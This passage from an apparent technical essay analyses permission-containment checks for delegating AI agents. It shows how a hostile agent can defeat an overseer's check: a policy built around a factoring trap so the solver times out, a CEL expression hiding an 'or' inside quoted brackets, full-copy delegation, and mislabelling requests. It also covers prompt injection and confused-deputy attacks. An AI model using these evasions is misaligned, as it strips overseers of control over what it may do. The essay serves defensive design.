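| Recursive child, conjunctive queries as parent | no |
| Recursive child and parent | no, and some have no certificate of any length |

When permissions use "and", "or" and "not", a certificate can divide the requests into cases. To show that the patterns "0?" and "1?" cover "??", the agent splits the names by their first letter, and each half falls within one pattern. The number of cases may double with each additional letter.

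A narrower recursive child of a simple parent does not always have a short certificate, and this result needs no unproved assumption. If one always existed, a program could decide the problem in exponential time by trying every short certificate, but the problem is complete for double exponential time. Some children may still have short proofs. For example, an agent could prove by induction that a recursive child stays within its parent and send the proof in a form that Lean can check. Sagiv's uniform containment test finds some such proofs automatically.

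### When the delegating agent writes the policy

Measurements on ordinary policies are a poor guide to what a hostile agent can do, because the agent can choose a policy that is hard to compare. Suppose the parent allows reading invoices, and the child copies that rule and adds another that allows reading payroll.csv if the call includes two numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633.

The counterexample is a payroll request with the numbers 89 and 97. If the agent instead multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, it can still include them in a request, and the enforcement point can check them with one multiplication. But a solver has to factor a 600-digit number to find the counterexample, which no published method can do in practice, so the solver times out. If a time-out counted as "narrower", the agent could then read the payroll file at any time.

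The overseer must therefore never treat a time-out as a yes. Refusing here blocks nothing legitimate, and even a simple rule-by-rule comparison would show that no parent rule covers the new one.

Small error rates are dangerous for a similar reason. Suppose a check, perhaps a language model, wrongly accepts 1% of broad grants at random. An agent that submits 100 different broad grants has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A sound check never accepts a broad grant, so extra attempts don't help the agent.

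Even a simple comparison of text can fail if the agent exploits how a program reads it. The March draft's bracket count for CEL is safe only if the program ignores brackets inside quoted text. Consider this child of "amount < 10000":

`(amount < 10000) && ("(" == "") || (amount < 1000000 && ")" != "")`

A program that counts the quoted brackets would treat everything after && as a single condition in balanced parentheses. But CEL parses the expression as two conditions joined by "or". The first is never true, and the second allows any amount below 1,000,000.

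With certificates, the overseer has to take both policies from the grants. If the agent could choose the statement to prove, it could send a valid proof about two harmless policies instead.

A hostile agent can also waste the overseer's time. If each check can run for up to one second, 3,600 hard grants would occupy a processor for an hour. The overseer can limit how many comparisons each agent may request, or it can require certificates, which shift most of the work to the agent.

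### What to do after "cannot tell"

Refusing outright is the simplest response, but it can lead to broader delegation. In Niyikiza's design, a child with the same permissions as its parent is valid. An agent whose narrow grant fails the comparison can therefore pass on everything it holds, and the enforcement point will accept it. In the March version, agents should not issue such copies. The June version allows them for purposes such as moving a grant to a new key, and lets enforcement points log them as unusual. A full copy issued soon after a narrow grant is rejected deserves attention.

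Making a child token also leaves its parent valid. A reviewer named Neil pointed this out on the OAuth mailing list in June 2026 and asked what would stop another agent in the chain from reusing the parent. Asor acknowledges this issue and relies on short lifetimes, keys tied to each holder, and revocation. Niyikiza requires a caller to prove that it holds the key for the last token in the chain, so a stolen copy of the parent token is not enough to call a tool. But the parent token's rightful holder can still use it to make requests for the second agent.

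Asking for a simpler grant keeps the permission narrow when the agent can rewrite the grant in a form that the check accepts. In PCM, "at most 81 and at least 81" can become "equal to 81". This takes another exchange of messages, and the agent has to know what to change. The overseer can name the condition it could not match, much as PCM gives instructions for resending an unreadable address. Sometimes no acceptable form exists, as with the #billing channel in Niyikiza's tokens. The agent then has to ask the issuer for a new token, which offline delegation was meant to avoid.

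It is often better to fall back on added conditions, with the enforcement point applying both the child policy C and its parent P. If C is contained in P, then "P and C" allows exactly the same requests as C, so an honest agent loses no permission. If C is broader, the combination removes only the excess. However, the enforcement point has to evaluate both policies on every request and needs access to the facts that P uses. If C was too broad by mistake, the second agent may find out only when a request fails halfway through its task.

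An overseer can also send doubtful grants to a person. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether teams of agents stay within a user's authorization, uses a monitor that can similarly require confirmation for a tool call instead of allowing or denying it. A reviewer cannot be expected to settle a containment question that the program could not, but can judge whether the second agent should have the permission anyway. If so, the approval should create a new grant, as in Sharma and Shah's design, rather than be recorded as a narrower version of the parent.

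PCM requires a named person to approve the exact terms of any new grant of this kind. The approver cannot be the recipient or the person behind the requesting agent, and can approve a grant for at most 24 hours. Niyikiza leaves approvals to extensions, which should specify what data an approver signs, how recent the approval must be and whose approval counts.

Human review delays the work and takes attention. When a check answers "not narrower", the overseer can show the reviewer a request that only the child allows, but "cannot tell" comes with no such example, so the reviewer has to read the whole policy. If many doubtful grants arrive, reviewers may start to approve them without reading. It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for cases where the enforcement point cannot apply the parent's conditions itself, for example because another organisation holds the facts.

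## What a narrower policy does not guarantee

Even if an exact check returns "narrower", the harm an agent can do depends on how tools carry out permitted requests, what other agents can do, and what the delegating agent can still do itself.

### Paths and the files they lead to

An agent asks for a file by sending a path. The policy restricts the text of the path, but the tool opens a file. Suppose a grant limits an agent to /data/reports. One enforcement point only checks that the path begins with the text "/data/reports". Another uses `path_containment`, the sample extension in Niyikiza's draft, which resolves ".." before it compares whole folder names. In the last row, `latest` is a symbolic link, a folder entry that redirects the tool to another location, here /payroll.

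| Path in the request | File the tool opens | Raw text check | Normalised check |
|---|---|---|---|
| /data/reports/q3.pdf | /data/reports/q3.pdf | allows | allows |
| /data/reports-private/pay.csv | /data/reports-private/pay.csv | allows | refuses |
| /data/reports/../pay.csv | /data/pay.csv | allows | refuses |
| /data/reports/latest/pay.csv | /payroll/pay.csv | allows | allows |

The mistake in the second row has occurred in real software. The reference software for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a file server. According to *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, that server could give access to unintended files whose paths began with the name of an allowed folder. A companion entry, *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), describes the problem with links. A July 2025 release fixed both.

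Niyikiza makes normalisation part of the rule, so a program that compares raw text does not conform to it. But normalising the text cannot reveal where a link leads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such servers, lists failing to resolve links before a check as a common mistake. A sample policy in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) requires paths to begin with "./workspace/" and separately tests for attempts to climb out of the folder. The final slash prevents the mistake in the second row and the separate test prevents the one in the third, but neither detects a link.

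If the same tool serves both agents, these mistakes do not make the child's grant broader than the parent's, because the parent may send any path that the child may send, and the tool opens the same file for both. But both grants allow more than their issuer intended.

The child's access can become broader than the parent's when different programs resolve the same path differently. Suppose the finance agent's file server refuses links that lead out of the folder, while the second agent's server follows them. Only the second agent can then open /payroll/pay.csv through such a link, even though its policy is contained in the parent's. To prevent this, every enforcement point and tool has to resolve paths the same way. An enforcement point can also open the file itself and pass the open file to the tool, so nobody can redirect a link between the check and the use.

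*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a more general remedy, in which a connector translates each tool call into the objects the policy refers to, such as the resource, its records and their fields. This removes the need to interpret raw text in the policy, but someone has to write a correct translation for every tool. Niyikiza instead leaves the tool responsible for finding the right resource.

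### Budgets that add up

Suppose the finance agent may spend another $1,000 today and creates two child grants with limits of $600 each. Each limit is lower than the parent's, but together the two child agents can spend $1,200.

Sharma and Shah therefore require that the budgets of children running at the same time add up to no more than the parent's remaining budget. They also require atomic accounting, in which reading the balance and subtracting from it happen as one step. Otherwise, two processes could both read a balance of $1,000 and each create a child with a $600 budget. With atomic accounting, the second process would read a balance of $400.

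Fixed shares can block useful work. If two children get $500 each and one needs $700 while the other needs $100, the enforcement point refuses a payment that the parent could afford. A shared running total avoids this, but every payment then has to update the same total. Niyikiza's tokens use neither method. An agent can sign any number of child tokens offline, and the tokens do not limit how many times an agent makes a permitted call.

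Muruaga's rule counts what a parent has already used against its child's limit, but several children can still overspend together. The proof doesn't rule this out because it compares each agent only with the one before it in a single chain.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

Suppose the finance agent lets an assistant read customer records, and a marketing agent lets the same assistant email outside addresses. Each grant stays within the parent agent's own permissions. With both grants, the assistant can send customer records to outsiders, which neither parent could do alone.

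In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that safety can fail this way with only three capabilities. Let a and b be permitted capabilities and f a forbidden one, with a single rule that a and b together produce f. An agent with only a is safe, and so is an agent with only b, but together they can reach f. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The result means that an overseer cannot establish that the whole system is safe by approving each grant separately.

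Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous.

A second theorem in the same paper limits the problem by showing that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. If the finance agent's capabilities are safe in every combination, its child grants cannot produce anything forbidden, however many it creates, because their combined capabilities are still a subset of its own. The danger arises when grants come from different parents, or when the parent could already do the forbidden thing and the overseer trusted it not to. A program can quickly test a particular group of agents by applying the rules to their combined capabilities, but it needs a complete list of the dangerous combinations.

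An overseer may also let a parent read confidential files or send external email, but forbid it to do both in one session. If the parent gives each permission to a different child, the two children can break the rule together even though each obeys it alone. Muruaga's enforcement point therefore keeps one history for the whole session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. This works only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the enforcement point admits actions one at a time. In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, a complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. An attacker can also read the files in one session and send them in another, because the history covers only one session.

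### Acting through another agent

An agent's permission is what enforcement points let it do directly. Its authority, as used here, also includes what it can get others to do. Suppose the second agent may read only overdue invoices from North. It tells the finance agent that it needs invoice 103, from East, to compare two amounts. The finance agent reads the invoice and replies with its contents. Each agent made only requests that its policy allowed, and nobody created a new grant, but the second agent now has the contents of an invoice that its grant excludes.

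This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use a permission they lack. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in a system folder. A user told it to write debugging output to the billing file in that folder. The compiler overwrote the file, although the user had no permission to write there.

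Agents face the same problem when they receive requests inside documents and messages. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an orchestrating agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message requests a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential. The tool can verify the caller, but it cannot detect that an email caused the payment. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially vulnerable because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions.

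A containment check could stop this attack if the sub-agent had to get its permission from the orchestrator, because permission to pay is not contained in permission to read. The check would not help if the sub-agent already had permission to pay, granted for other work.

One remedy is to limit an agent to what everyone in the chain of requests is allowed to do. Tallam uses this rule and writes that it prevents confused deputies by design. In the invoice example, the enforcement point would refuse the request for invoice 103 because the second agent is not allowed to read it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user without access to a personnel database asks an agent to list all salaries. The agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

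To apply this rule, the enforcement point must identify whose request the agent is carrying out. A language model that handles several requests at once may attribute an action to the wrong request. The rule can also be too strict. It would have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the user had no permission to write to that file either.

Niyikiza's tokens can avoid this by combining a resource's name with the permission to use it. In the compiler example, the user would supply a token for the output file, and the compiler would use its own permission only for the statistics. The user could not create a token for the billing file. Zagidulin and Caballero also favour this approach. They consider that systems that decide by the caller's identity, including Cedar, are still vulnerable. But the program has to use the right token for each request, and an attacker can still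 steer an agent among the resources that a single token covers.

An overseer can also use indirect access to keep control. The finance agent could run a small program that forwards the second agent's requests for overdue invoices from North, and switch it off when the task ends. The second agent would never hold a permission of its own. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses looked only at who held which access rights, and so had "proven" that capability systems could not enforce revocation.

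### What remains after delegation

A narrower child grant limits the second agent, but the finance agent keeps its full permission. If the second agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions and repeats them in its report, the finance agent may use that permission to follow them. Niyikiza recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, which limits the damage from a compromised planner. The planner can still misuse its own token, so it helps to keep untrusted text away from agents with broad grants.

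The child can also keep running after someone has shut down its parent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes these orphaned agents and recommends that revocation interrupt work in progress, because a check at the start of a task cannot detect later changes. Sharma and Shah require each delegation record to state the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect. For high-risk permissions, they recommend short-lived grants that the system validates online.

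Revoking one grant may not end access. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that preserves access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This protects other people's work, but someone who revokes one chain may wrongly believe that access has ended.

### Purposes and personal data

Some limits depend on what an action means. Ibrahim and Li want delegations to state the purposes for which an agent may act. A program can compare the text of two purposes and confirm that "collections/reminders" falls under "collections", but someone still has to decide whether a particular email is a reminder or an advertisement. An agent that labels its own requests can call an advertisement a reminder.

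Limits on content raise the same difficulty. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a gate that inspects the content of each tool call. It blocks a request to create a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, because the text contains a social security number, even though the user is allowed to create tickets. A simple pattern can find a social security number in its usual format, but deciding whether "the tenant in flat 4 who lost his job" is personal data requires judgement.

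Suppose a parent grant allows tickets without personal data, and the child grant also requires that the tickets belong to the billing project. The child is contained in the parent whatever "personal data" means. But if the judge misses personal data in 2% of the billing tickets that contain it, those tickets get through under either grant.

A child policy can also turn out broader than its parent when two judges disagree. Suppose the parent forbids customer names and the child forbids personal data. Every customer name is personal data, so the child appears narrower. The enforcement point looks up names in a customer list and uses a language model to detect personal data. If a ticket contains "Ann Lee owes $400", and the list includes "Ann Lee" but the model misses the name, the child allows a ticket that the parent refuses. The proof relied on the fact that every customer name is personal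 data, but the two judges' answers don't always follow that rule. Applying both the parent's and the child's conditions to every request would prevent this.

In Muruaga's tests, the enforcement point assigns each tool to a class, such as "read" or "write", and its protection depends on those labels being correct. On ASB, 60 of the 200 attacks designed to be stealthy succeeded because two data-export tools were labeled as ordinary writing tools. With correct labels, the existing rule against reading data and then sending it outside would have stopped them. In a separate test on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted malicious calls directly into the agent's work, and 18 of 609 succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action belonged to the same class as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. Comparing the parent and child grants would not reveal either problem, because both grants use the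 same labels.

Designers can replace some judgements with calculations. In one policy that Palumbo and colleagues describe, the enforcement point repeats the agent's selection from a list and requires the result to match. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest hotel, it can find the lowest price itself and refuse any other booking. The enforcement point still has to interpret the user's request correctly. Palumbo and colleagues also check separately whether the user asked for the action, because permission to use an email address does not show that the user wanted to send a message there.

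### Objections to the check itself

If an overseer stopped comparing grants and changed nothing else, the two children with $600 limits could still overspend together, and either could now receive a limit of $5,000. Dangerous combinations, confused deputies and careless judges would also remain, and agents could hold broader permissions when these problems arose. The problems therefore do not count against containment checks, but they show that an overseer needs other controls as well.

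Differences in interpretation are more serious for the check. If two file servers resolve the same path differently, or two judges disagree about a ticket, the second agent may be able to do something its parent cannot. The proof is still correct about the written policies, but the enforcement points are applying different policies. The overseer has to fix these differences before anyone can trust a "yes" from the check.

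Requiring containment can also be the wrong rule. For example, the finance agent never had permission to use the outside agency's phone system, so the overseer needs to approve such a permission as a separate grant.

The check can also do harm by refusing a useful grant, because the finance agent may then use its own, broader permission to make the requests on the second agent's behalf. Zagidulin and Caballero observe that bans on delegation only hide it. An overseer who looks only at accepted grants would not notice this workaround.
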